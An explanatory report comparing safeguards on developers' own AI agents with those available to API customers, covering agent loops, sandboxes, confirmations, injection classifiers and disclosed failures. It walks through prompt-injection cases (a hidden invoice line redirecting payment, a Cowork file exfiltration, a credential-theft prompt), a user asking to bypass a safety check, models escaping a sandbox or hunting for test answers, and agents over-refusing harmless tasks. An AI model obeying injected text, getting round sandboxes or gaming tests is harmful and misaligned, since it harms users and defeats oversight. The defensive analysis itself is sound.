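# First-party agents and third-party agents built on the same AI model: safeguards, duties and safety frameworks

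## How one model becomes two kinds of agent

An AI agent is a computer program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as opening web pages, editing files or sending messages, with only occasional human supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of European law, distinguishes agents, which can plan and adapt over a long sequence of actions, from older AI applications, which respond to one instruction at a time.

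Model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the underlying models. They also build and run first-party agents, which they sell as finished products. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, both write software. The same companies sell access to the model itself through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. An API customer, such as a bank, a start-up or an individual, can use that model to build its own agent, called a third-party agent.

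First-party and third-party agents can run on the same model. Anthropic's engineers write in *How we contain Claude across products* that the company's servers cannot distinguish between requests from Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, and requests from any other API client. The agents differ in the software around the model and in who maintains it.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces text and nothing else. To act, it needs a scaffold, also called a harness: software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of actions. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* places this loop at the heart of every AI agent. It has four steps:

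1. The scaffold sends the model the user's task, some standing instructions and a list of the tools available.
2. The model replies with a final answer or with a structured request to use a tool, for instance to run a command or click on a given point of the screen.
3. The scaffold carries out the request, or blocks it.
4. The scaffold sends the result back to the model, which produces the next request.

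The loop ends when a reply contains no request for a tool.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a coding example in which a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests for one file of a program. On the first turn, the model requests a command that runs the tests. The scaffold runs it and returns the output, which shows three failed tests. The model then requests the contents of the file and its tests. On the third turn, it requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. Its fourth reply contains only text, so the loop stops. Larger jobs take dozens of tool calls, and unless someone sets a limit on turns or spending, the loop runs until the model stops requesting tools.

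In computer use, the tools are a screen, a mouse and a keyboard. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes 17 of them, including ones for taking a screenshot, clicking and typing. The model receives a screenshot and returns the coordinates of a click. The customer's application then performs the click on a computer it controls, takes a new screenshot and sends it back. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same cycle and compares the customer's harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse. Both companies let the model put several actions into one reply, so an application that asks for confirmation only once per turn could ask after a payment has already gone through. Anthropic warns that an application which asks a person to confirm important actions must do so before each action, because one batch can complete a multistep operation within a single turn.

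A browsing agent can also use screenshots and clicks within a browser window, or it can work on the page directly. Anthropic offers a separate browser tool that reads and acts on the page without needing a full desktop, and OpenAI documents a variant in which the model writes short scripts to control the browser.

The model does not act on the machine directly in any of these settings. The scaffold carries out step 3, so whoever controls the scaffold can require confirmation of the model's proposed action, filter it or block it outright before it takes effect. Most of the differences between first-party and third-party agents arise from this control over the scaffold.

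### Three questions, and the cases that blur them

Someone has to write an agent's loop, run its environment (the computer on which its actions take effect) and deal with its user. Anthropic does all three when Claude runs code inside claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, because the code runs on Anthropic's own servers. When a customer builds directly on the computer use tool, the customer takes on all three jobs. It writes the loop and supplies the machine, and Anthropic tells it to inform its own users of the risks and obtain their consent.

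Plenty of agents fall between these poles.

| Arrangement | Who writes the loop | Who runs the environment | Who deals with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer's own product | Model developer | Model developer, or the user on their own machine | Model developer |
| Built from scratch on the API | API customer | API customer | API customer |
| Built with the model developer's toolkit | Model developer | API customer | API customer |
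| Run on the model developer's hosted service | Model developer | Model developer or API customer | API customer |
| Run on a cloud company's hosted service | Model developer | Cloud company, by default | API customer |

Claude Code, in the first row, is a first-party agent by any reasonable standard, but it runs on the user's machine and has access to the user's files. The second question alone therefore cannot determine whether an agent is first-party or third-party.

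A toolkit lets a customer run the developer's agent loop in its own product. Anthropic's Agent SDK (a software development kit, or library of ready-made code) contains the Claude Code program and, according to Anthropic, runs the same loop with the same built-in tools. The customer operates it and decides which tools the agent may use without asking. In the default mode, a call to a tool that the customer has not approved in advance triggers an approval routine written by the customer. If the customer has not written one, the toolkit denies the call. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* forbids customers to present the finished product as Claude Code, which leaves little doubt that the customer is the one dealing with the user. OpenAI's equivalent divides control in a similar way. In OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the customer's application runs the harness, including approvals and records, and can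 keep it separate from the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach.

On a hosted agent service, the model developer both writes and runs the loop. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* explains that the customer specifies the model, instructions and tools, then chooses whether the sandbox runs on Anthropic's infrastructure or its own. OpenAI opened a similar service to all developers in September 2026, and its *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) says the service gives them the harness and infrastructure behind Codex. OpenAI's *Architecture* divides the service into a harness, which OpenAI hosts; an environment, which either side can supply or the customer can omit; and an application server, the customer's code that connects the agent to its product. These parts correspond almost exactly to the three questions. Anthropic does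 not currently offer its computer use tool in Managed Agents, so a customer that wants Claude to operate a desktop with that tool must run the loop itself.

Cloud platforms bring in another company. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers Claude by two routes. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Anthropic operates the route of that name, while AWS handles sign-in and billing. On the other route, Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the servers that run the model. AWS lists both firms as data processors for the first route. Anthropic lists only itself for prompts and answers, and AWS for billing and identity data, and this split probably explains why the two descriptions differ. For a customer that runs its own loop, the three answers are the same on either route. But the company that runs the model differs, and that company can add or omit checks around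 it. Anthropic's newer features also reach Bedrock on AWS's schedule.

Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, still in preview, is the most mixed arrangement. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* describes a service that combines OpenAI's models and the Codex harness with AWS's computers, keeping both the model and the agent's runtime inside AWS. Each agent has its own AWS identity, whose permissions limit what it can reach, and logs every action, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026). If an agent does damage, OpenAI, AWS and the customer will each have controlled part of it.

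All of these are still third-party agents, because a customer assembles them and offers them to users. But the customer inherits much more protection with some than with others, so a claim about "agents built on the API" may hold for only some rows of the table.

### Where a safeguard can sit

Anthropic sorts the dangers into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. It places its defences in the model, the environment and the external content that the agent reads. Defences can also be placed in the customer's account, which matters more once a company sells access to strangers.

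Training can make a model refuse some requests and ignore some tricks. This is a model-level safeguard, and it is present wherever the model is used. Anthropic concedes that such defences shape what an agent is inclined to do but don't strictly limit what it can do. Anthropic's engineers also count classifiers and probes as model-level safeguards. A classifier is an automated check that flags or blocks inputs, outputs or actions, and a probe is a classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Both are better understood as system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). The distinction matters because a customer can use the model without these checks. For example, Anthropic runs classifiers on the screenshots that its computer use tools return, but customers whom they don't suit can ask support to turn them off.

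The environment can impose harder limits. If a password never enters the sandbox, nobody can trick the agent into sending it out. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code that looked like routine work but contained a request to copy out secret credentials. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the theft. This was one prompt in one in-house test, so the rate should not be generalised, but it does show that a well-trained model can offer little protection when a dangerous instruction looks legitimate.

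Attackers can hide instructions in the material an agent reads, such as web pages, emails, documents and the output of other programs, to make the agent act against its user. This is called prompt injection. Checking the software that fetches the material is not enough to prevent it. A connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can pass every security review and still deliver a project description that an attacker has tampered with. A scaffold can scan the text before the model receives it, but no scan will catch everything.

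For each customer account, the company that sells access to the model can ask who the customer is, require it to follow rules and limit its use. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS must state their intended use and accept Anthropic's Usage Policy before they can make a request. Anthropic sets the rate limits on that platform, while AWS sets them on Bedrock. These measures apply directly to the customer and affect the customer's own users only indirectly, through the customer.

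### One invoice agent, built twice

A wholesaler wants an agent to read the PDF invoices its suppliers email and pay them through the bank's website. Its accounts clerk could use a browser agent that the model developer sells as a finished product. Or the wholesaler could subscribe to a service from a small accounting-software firm, which has written its own scaffold and uses the same model through the API. In that case, the software firm is the API customer and the clerk is the user.

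The loop is the same in both versions. The model requests an invoice, and the scaffold returns the invoice's text. The model then requests the bank's payment page, fills in the payee, account number and amount, and proposes clicking the button that sends the money.

Now suppose one PDF contains a line of white text on a white background, addressed to any AI system, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the user has already approved the new account. The clerk cannot see the line, but the model may well receive it with the rest of the file. Training might lead the model to disregard it. A classifier might flag the text first, or the environment might permit payments only to accounts on an approved list. Checks on the customer's account would do almost nothing, because the attacker is a supplier and has no account with the model developer. Those checks would matter if the software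 firm were committing the fraud.

The last safeguard before an agent makes a payment is a pause for a person to confirm it. OpenAI and Anthropic both advise API customers to have a person confirm financial transactions. The model developer can build this pause into its own finished product, but in the API version the software firm must build it, and in the right place, or the payment goes through without confirmation. The firm may also know less than it needs to about how the model behaves. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing information gaps between those who supply a model, those who build a system on it and those who use the system.

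Comparing how well the two invoice agents are protected requires a list of each agent's safeguards and measurements of how well they work. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or test scenarios in which the attack works. Much of the published evidence is in system cards, the reports in which model developers describe a release's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The wholesaler can learn little about the second agent from a figure for the first unless the testers also tried the model without the product's protections.

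A safety framework is a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a developer must have in place. A framework that judged only the developer's own products could underestimate the agents that other people build. Frameworks depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, scaffolds and computing time. A customer with a better scaffold than the testers had could bring out abilities that the tests missed. One business customer quoted in OpenAI's launch announcement reports that its score on an internal evaluation rose from 0.71 to 0.85 with the Agents API. That is a testimonial, with neither the test nor the model named, but it suggests that the scaffold can greatly affect what a model can do.

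## Listing the safeguards on the model developer's own agents

If the wholesaler in the invoice example buys a finished agent, its clerk gets safeguards that the model developer has already designed. At OpenAI, those safeguards have changed along with the products. Operator, its first browser agent, used screenshots and clicks to operate a remote web browser. ChatGPT agent replaced it and added a terminal (a text window for running commands) and links to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI has since closed both. Its help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work, an agent for long office tasks whose "cloud browser" runs on a remote computer. ChatGPT Work shares a desktop app with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic's agents include code execution inside claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act in the user's own browser.

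OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) groups risks by which party is "misaligned": a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a harmful mistake, or a hostile website. Anthropic's three risks are nearly the same. Most safeguards work against more than one of these risks. For example, a confirmation step can catch an order for the wrong shoes and can also interrupt a theft.

### Refusals and blocked sites

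OpenAI graded the tasks a user might give Operator, and the steps within them, by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. For example, Operator had to ask for confirmation before buying shoes and was not allowed to buy shares at all. OpenAI trained these refusals into the model. On an internal test set, Operator refused 97% of harmful tasks, such as buying illicit goods. On another set, it refused 94% of the tasks that OpenAI had ruled out as too risky for an early product, including banking transactions. This caution also led Operator to refuse more harmless requests than GPT-4o, the model it was built on. On a standard test for unnecessary refusals, Operator scored 55%, against 90% for GPT-4o.

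The ban on banking addressed error more than misuse, since a user authorized to move money can still lose it to a mistyped account number. ChatGPT agent kept the ban but followed it less reliably than Operator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, 89% of the time, compared with 98% for the last version of Operator. Either agent would usually have refused the wholesaler's job.

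The launch version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* restricted the cloud browser to public pages. The browser could not sign in or pay, and it stopped when a site required either. The current version lets the agent work on sites where the user has signed in, and it lists reconciling invoices as a suitable task. Payments now require confirmation. OpenAI still reserves the right to restrict particular actions and warns that the user may have to complete the last step, so the clerk cannot assume that a bank transfer will go through.

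Claude in Chrome has a similar mix of bans and warnings. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* prohibits Claude from trading shares, collecting facial images and bypassing captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Claude must ask before it opens a financial site, and Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts. Anthropic lists entering sensitive information among the actions that need confirmation, but also lists inputting sensitive data among the things Claude may not do, and the two rules are hard to reconcile.

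Some safeguards work regardless of the model's judgement. OpenAI stopped both Operator and ChatGPT agent from opening certain websites, and ChatGPT agent's blocklist covered its connected services as well as its browser. Anthropic blocks adult sites and known piracy sites. Text on a web page cannot override a blocklist, but a blocklist only blocks the sites on it, and Anthropic admits that its own has probably missed some.

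### Confirmations and watch mode

OpenAI tested Operator's model without its safeguards on 100 ordinary tasks, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

OpenAI's main safeguard against mistakes was to make Operator pause for the user's confirmation before any action with an effect outside the browser, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. In a test of 607 risky tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Because the two figures are so close, OpenAI probably assumed that users catch nearly every mistake they see, which is optimistic.

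ChatGPT agent asked the user for confirmation in 91% of relevant cases, and OpenAI says flaws in the test make this an underestimate. The rate was higher for the most serious actions. The agent asked every time before completing a financial transaction or changing who could access a file, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message.

In both products, OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation, although to the user the request looks like a fixed step in the software. The safeguard therefore depends on the model recognising that an action is consequential. A model that has misread a page may also misjudge whether to ask, and an attacker who has gained influence over the model might get it to act without asking. OpenAI describes confirmations as speed bumps for attackers, which seems about right.

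Watch mode automatically paused Operator or ChatGPT agent if the user became inactive or left the page while the agent was working somewhere sensitive, such as an email or bank account. The product did the pausing, so this safeguard did not depend on the model in the same way. It helped against mistakes and hidden instructions if the user was actually watching. OpenAI also listed it as a defence against harmful requests from users, but it seems unlikely to help much there, since the person supervising the agent is the one making the request.

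With the cloud browser, by contrast, a user can start a task, close the computer and let ChatGPT continue, including on sites where the user has signed in. It pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. OpenAI does not list watch mode among the cloud browser's safeguards, and it would be hard to fit into a product that people are meant to leave running. The cloud browser therefore relies more on confirmations, which still cover bookings, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse or create a financial or legal commitment. OpenAI's guide does not specify whether the model or the scaffold triggers them.

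By default, the cloud browser also needs the user's approval before it visits a new website. The user can let ChatGPT check addresses instead, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Permission to visit a site does not cover consequential actions on it.

OpenAI has also changed how its agents handle passwords. With ChatGPT agent, the user took control of the browser to sign in, and the product stopped taking screenshots until the user handed control back. The cloud browser instead provides a form that sends the username and password directly to the remote browser without exposing them to the model. Before the form appears, a separate model checks the request for signs of phishing, an attempt to trick someone into revealing a password. The account is less well protected than the password, because the browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears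 it.

OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the built-in browser asks the user before it interacts with a website, and again before purchases, deletions and sharing personal information. When Codex operates other desktop programs, OpenAI requires the user's permission for each one, though the user can allow a program permanently. For connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that the "Always allow" option is unavailable to members of company-managed workspaces and for actions that need extra safety review. Permanent permissions save time, but the user then gets no prompt even when one would have helped.

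### Approval fatigue

Claude Code initially asked users for approval too often. It could read files freely but needed permission to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because most users were programmers, who could read a command and judge its risk.

People approved about 93% of the requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of what a coding agent proposes is presumably harmless. But Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew, and it noticed the problem within weeks of launch. A prompt that people approve by reflex gives little protection, and it may be worse than having no prompt if it makes everyone think someone is checking.

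Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They had mostly stopped checking each step and instead waited for signs that the agent had gone off course. This is a sensible way to supervise a competent assistant, but it becomes harder as commands grow longer, and harder still when someone runs several agents at once.

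Anthropic responded by putting Claude Code in a sandbox, so that it could do routine work without asking. Permission prompts fell by 84%, but this figure does not show how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented or whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. Anthropic's other response was auto mode, in which a model makes many of the approval decisions.

### Automated checks on content and actions

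An automated check can examine an agent's inputs or its planned actions. Operator's injection monitor examined inputs by monitoring the screen, and it paused the agent when it detected possible hidden instructions. In a test with 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions (exercises in which testers play the attacker), it missed one. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, about one in 300.

OpenAI reports that after testers found new attacks in one session, it raised the share of attacks the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in one day. This speed is an advantage of system-level safeguards, since nobody has to retrain the agent's model. But the 99% calls for some caution, because the earlier 79% may be a better guide to how the monitor would handle attacks its designers had not yet seen.

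Claude Code's auto mode uses probes to examine the material that tools bring in and a classifier to judge the commands the agent proposes. The classifier approves safer commands without asking the user. The probes target outside attackers, while the classifier also catches the model's own errors, including what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, where the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, without being attacked or asked to do so.

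Anthropic reports that auto mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of overeager actions. The low rate of false alarms makes it bearable to use, but because of the misses, Anthropic presents it as one layer inside a sandbox and not as a replacement for one. A person who approves nearly everything might do no better, but Anthropic does not compare auto mode with human approval on the same set of actions.

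It is important to check incoming material as it arrives, because once a hidden instruction has caused an agent to send data out, the log may show only a successful request from an authorised program. Anthropic therefore accepts some delay to inspect tool results before the model receives them. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through intermediary software that can do this inspection, and a small, fast model is enough for it.

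Claude in Chrome uses the same pairing. One classifier checks incoming content for injected instructions, and another checks every action before it runs and, if it detects a risk, blocks the action or pauses for approval. "Automatically approve" is the default in the extension's side panel, where Claude in Chrome runs as a Cowork session, so a user who wants to review every action has to change the setting. In Anthropic's own tests of the current configuration, known attack techniques succeeded less than 0.08% of the time.

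OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is called Auto-review. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, approval requests normally go to the user, who can choose to send them to a reviewer agent instead. The reviewer looks for data theft, any attempt to find passwords, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions. It denies anything it rates as a critical risk and allows a high-risk action only if the user has given enough authority for it. If the review fails or times out, the action does not go ahead.

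Auto-review in Codex has a narrower scope than the classifier in Claude in Chrome. It covers only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox or using a blocked network connection. Actions inside the sandbox proceed without review, so the safeguard depends on the sandbox having sensible limits. Codex also requires approval whenever a connected tool labels an action as destructive, but this protection depends heavily on the tool's labels being accurate.

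OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says that models in ChatGPT Work review important actions involving connected tools before they take effect, mainly to prevent unauthorised sharing of sensitive information. OpenAI's guide to the cloud browser mentions the phishing check and the check on website addresses, and says the company tests for prompt injection, but it does not mention a monitor that reads every screen, like the one in Operator. Such a monitor may still be running, but a customer could not tell from OpenAI's help pages.

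### Limits on what the agent can reach

OpenAI let ChatGPT agent's terminal make only GET requests, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page, and only to download images or certain datasets, such as official government statistics. Restricting the destinations matters as much as restricting the type of request, because a program can send data out in the address it requests. OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations for the agent, so that an attacker could not extract anything from it.

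Codex goes further and has no network access by default. On a user's computer, the operating system enforces a sandbox that lets Codex change files only in the current project folder and temporary folders, and keeps the project's version history read-only. In the cloud, Codex runs in a container, an isolated compartment on a shared computer. During setup, the container can go online to install software and can use any passwords or keys the task requires. The system removes those secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user chooses otherwise.

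Web search could undermine this isolation, so by default Codex searches a stored index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. The index could still contain an attacker's text, but it is harder to plant a page there for a specific victim at a specific time. A user can turn off both the sandbox and the approvals with a single setting, which OpenAI labels dangerous and advises against.

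Anthropic uses three degrees of isolation, depending on what the agent has to reach and how well its users can supervise it.

When Claude runs code in claude.ai, it uses a container on Anthropic's servers, with storage that lasts for one session. The agent cannot damage the user's computer because it has no access to that computer. Anthropic mainly wanted to protect its own systems and keep customers isolated from one another. This setup makes Claude less useful, since it has no lasting workspace and cannot use the user's files.

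Claude Code needs those files, so it runs on the user's machine. Its sandbox uses operating-system protections, Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux, and Codex uses the same two. By default, Claude Code can read files and write inside the project folder, but it cannot use the network. An agent under an attacker's influence may still read a secret, but the network block keeps it from sending the secret out. Anthropic has published the sandbox's code, so outsiders can inspect it.

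Cowork is for office workers. Anthropic does not expect them to judge technical commands, so it wanted a boundary that did not rely on their approval. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine can access only those user files that are in the folder the user has selected or in a Claude settings folder. Passwords stay in the real computer's password store. The user can make a folder read-only, or allow Claude to edit files but not delete them. If Claude misbehaves, it can still ruin the contents of an editable folder, but the design is meant to confine the damage to that folder until the user connects other services.

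Cowork no longer runs entirely inside its virtual machine. In the first version, the agent loop ran inside it, which Anthropic saw as an advantage because no program outside had the authority to grant an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside, a change that it says had minimal effect on security. It also moved out local connectors, the small programs that link Claude to other software on the same computer. They now run like any other program the user installs, and a company's administrator decides which to allow.

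### Accounts and administrators

Each confirmation or sandbox rule deals with one action at a time, so account enforcement is better suited to users who repeatedly try to misuse an agent. OpenAI used automated systems and human reviewers to look for abuse of Operator and ChatGPT agent, and reserved the right to act against offenders.

ChatGPT agent had the most elaborate safeguards, which were aimed at biological weapons because OpenAI had classed its capability in that field as "High". A quick classifier identified conversations about biology and passed them to a reasoning model, which checked whether an answer was safe to show. The system monitored all of the agent's traffic, including user messages, tool calls and final answers. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous material. Reviewers with expertise in biological threats also helped find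 and ban offenders, including people who returned under new accounts, and OpenAI could notify the police in extreme cases. OpenAI expected a would-be attacker to need the model's help for weeks or months, so a ban could still prevent harm after a few dangerous answers had got through.

Administrators at business customers can restrict which tools ChatGPT Work connects to, what it does with them and how it uses the network. They can also limit Claude in Chrome to a list of approved sites and restrict which folders Cowork can open.

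Company logs for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent contained its conversations but not its individual actions, such as its use of the virtual computer. OpenAI says the logs for ChatGPT Work also cover actions, which could help an employer work out why an agent paid the wrong supplier.

### Failures that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic has described several cases in which its own safeguards failed or had unwelcome effects, including the February 2026 exercise in which Claude copied out secret credentials.

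Another group of failures involved timing. When someone opens a project folder, Claude Code prompts them to confirm that they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let a malicious project run code before the user had answered. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, and those settings could launch a program. The permission prompt worked as intended but appeared too late. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before reading or acting on such settings.

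Cowork's network filter allowed connections only to approved domains, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's own key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was an approved domain.

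The virtual machine and the list both worked as designed. Anthropic had treated an approved domain as a safe destination, but approving a domain allowed everything that anyone could do there, including uploading files to a stranger's account. Anthropic fixed the problem with software inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to its service and rejects any request without that session's credentials. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from others. An API customer that builds a similar desktop agent would not get this fix automatically, and might not know that it needed one.

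Isolation also made it harder for companies to defend their networks, because the security software many of them use to detect suspicious activity on employees' computers could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs, but concedes that reading logs afterwards is no substitute for live monitoring.

Anthropic reports that mature components, such as the virtual machine software and the operating-system sandboxes, worked, while the parts it had written itself failed. The sample is small and Anthropic chose which cases to describe, but the pattern fits a general rule in computer security that older code has survived more attacks. This is a concern for API customers, who have to write a good deal of new code around the model and may have less security expertise than Anthropic.

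The table groups each product's main safeguards by where they operate. All the products also benefit from the general safety training of the models they run on. A dash means the company descriptions cited here include no safeguard specific to the product.

| Product | Trained into the model | Checks and approvals around the model | Environment and access | Account or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
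| Operator (closed) | Refusals; confirmations; resistance to injection | Watch mode; injection monitor | Remote browser; blocked sites | Abuse review |
| ChatGPT agent (closed) | Refusals; confirmations; resistance to injection | Watch mode; injection monitors; biology monitor | Remote browser; restricted terminal network; memory off; blocked sites | Scanning and bans; administrator controls |
| ChatGPT Work, cloud browser | – | Confirmations; site permissions; phishing check on sign-in | Separate remote browser; passwords hidden from the model | Administrator controls; logs of actions |
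| Codex | – | User approvals; optional Auto-review | Operating-system sandbox or cloud container; network off by default; stored search index | Administrator controls |
| claude.ai code execution | – | – | Container on Anthropic's servers; temporary files | – |
| Claude Code | – | Permission prompts; auto mode; inspection of tool results | Operating-system sandbox; network off by default | – |
| Claude Cowork | – | Inspection of tool results | Virtual machine for code; selected folders; network filter; passwords kept outside | Folder and connector limits; exported logs |
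| Claude in Chrome | Resistance to injection | Classifiers on content and actions; confirmations | Blocked sites | Administrator site lists |

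## Finding which safeguards come with the API

The software firm that builds the wholesaler's second invoice agent buys access to a model and whatever checks the model developer runs on its own servers. It gets none of the software in the finished products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe those checks in their computer-use documentation, and following a single payment through that documentation shows where the checks can apply.

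### One payment, from request to click

Suppose the agent has read an invoice and now has to enter the payment on the bank's website. The firm's application sends the model the task and declares that the computer-use tool is available. In the loop Google describes, the application also sends a screenshot of the current screen. OpenAI's models often request a screenshot first.

The model replies with proposed actions. OpenAI returns them as an ordered list, such as a click followed by text to type. It labels this reply "completed", which means only that the model has finished writing it. Anthropic returns a separate block for each action. The application must run the blocks in order, stop at the first failure and report a result for every block. Google gives positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid and adds a short explanation of each action's purpose.

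The firm's code then moves the mouse. If the firm has shrunk the screenshot, its code must convert the model's coordinates back to match the real screen, and a mistake there can make it click the wrong button.

The developers' servers can check each request when it arrives and each reply before it leaves. At either point they can refuse, add a warning or steer the model. They don't connect to the bank's website, so after they send a reply, only the firm's code can stop a click until the next screenshot arrives.

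OpenAI recommends code execution for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The model writes scripts, and the customer's application runs them. A single script could enter the payee, fill in the amount and press the payment button, so a pause between the model's replies would come after the payment. OpenAI therefore tells customers to enforce permissions inside the functions that the script calls and in the environment that runs it.

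OpenAI's sample code prints each script and waits for someone to type "yes" before running it. This would do little to protect an accounts clerk, who probably can't read the script. OpenAI calls the prompt a conservative demonstration and says that a real product needs rules for specific actions. It also warns that the sample's 30-second timeout limits only how long the application waits, so a script could keep running after that.

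### Checks on what the agent reads

Anthropic's injection classifiers run by default and scan what the computer-use tools return. If they flag something, they steer Claude to check whether the instruction came from the customer. In September 2025, Anthropic described a stricter version that steered Claude to ask the user for confirmation before its next action. The newer version is more practical for agents that run unattended, but it leaves the decision to the model the attacker is trying to fool. Anthropic's guide does not mention warning the customer, so the software firm might not learn of a failed attack.

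Google's injection detection is off by default. It checks screenshots for hidden instructions and blocks execution when it finds them, but it works only with Gemini 3.5 Flash or later models. Google's sample agent loop turns detection on, but the minimal example at the top of the guide leaves it off, so a programmer could easily copy the version without it. Google also claims to have trained Gemini 3.5 Flash to resist injection, but The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* points out that Google provided no published research or test results to support this claim.

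OpenAI's first computer-use tool, now deprecated, could attach a "pending safety check" to the model's reply. Unless the customer acknowledged the check, the API returned an error and the agent could not continue. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a customer trying to automate Windows shows a check with the code "malicious_instructions" and asks how to make the agent ignore it. The customer presumably saw the check as an obstacle, and many other customers are likely to see it the same way.

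The current tool still has these checks. OpenAI's *Safety checks* confirms that the company runs them on computer use, and OpenAI's sample program stops when one is pending. OpenAI advises customers to add a human approval routine only if their application can handle the checks. Its computer-use guides give little detail about what triggers a check, so a customer cannot easily tell which attacks it would catch.

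OpenAI mentions pending checks only for the computer tool. With code execution, the model sends its script through an ordinary function call, so a customer that follows OpenAI's recommendation for GPT-6 Astra may lose the built-in warning. OpenAI may run other checks on that traffic, but a customer would need to ask to be sure.

The invoice attack also exposes a gap in the screenshot checks. White text on a white background does not show up in a screenshot, so Google's detector would miss it. If the agent reads the PDF on screen, the attack fails because the model can't see the line either. But if the firm's code extracts the PDF's text and passes it to the model, the model receives the hidden line as ordinary text. Anthropic's classifiers cover what its computer-use tools return, not the output of a PDF reader that the firm wrote itself. How the firm reads invoices could therefore matter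 more here than which developer's model it uses.

### Checks on what the agent is about to do

Google can attach a safety decision to each proposed action that allows it, requires confirmation or blocks it. Seven categories of rules cover payments, sensitive records, messages, new accounts, changes to files, privacy consent and legal agreements. The payment rule, which blocks payments or requires confirmation for them, applies directly to the invoice agent.

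Customers can disable some of these rules, but Google warns that the model may still ask for confirmation. Google therefore tells all customers, including those who have disabled rules, to write code that handles safety decisions. Google added the warning in June 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a third-party log of changes to the documentation.

When a payment needs confirmation, Google's reply contains the proposed click and a short explanation. The firm's application is supposed to show this to the clerk. If the clerk agrees, the application clicks the button and adds an acknowledgement to the result it sends back. Google therefore receives the acknowledgement after the click, when the money may already have left the account.

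A missing acknowledgement can still stop the agent from continuing. In a bug report about a 2025 preview model, a user called anant-acog says Google's API rejected a result because it lacked one. But an acknowledgement is just a value that the customer's code sets to "true", so Google's server can't verify whether a person saw the question.

In Google's own sample code, the routine that should ask the user prints a message and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. It is obviously a placeholder, but it would run. The main agent loop, which Google invites customers to assemble by copying earlier steps, doesn't check the safety decision. An agent built from that loop alone would click without asking the user and then, if the API still behaves as it did in the bug report, get an error.

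Even a block depends partly on the customer, whose application should halt or handle the interruption, according to Google. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) also describes a stronger control, a monitor that prevents actions Google prohibits and blocks sites known for illegal or dangerous content. It adds that Google's terms forbid customers to bypass a required confirmation, although Google can penalize a bypass under those terms only after it happens.

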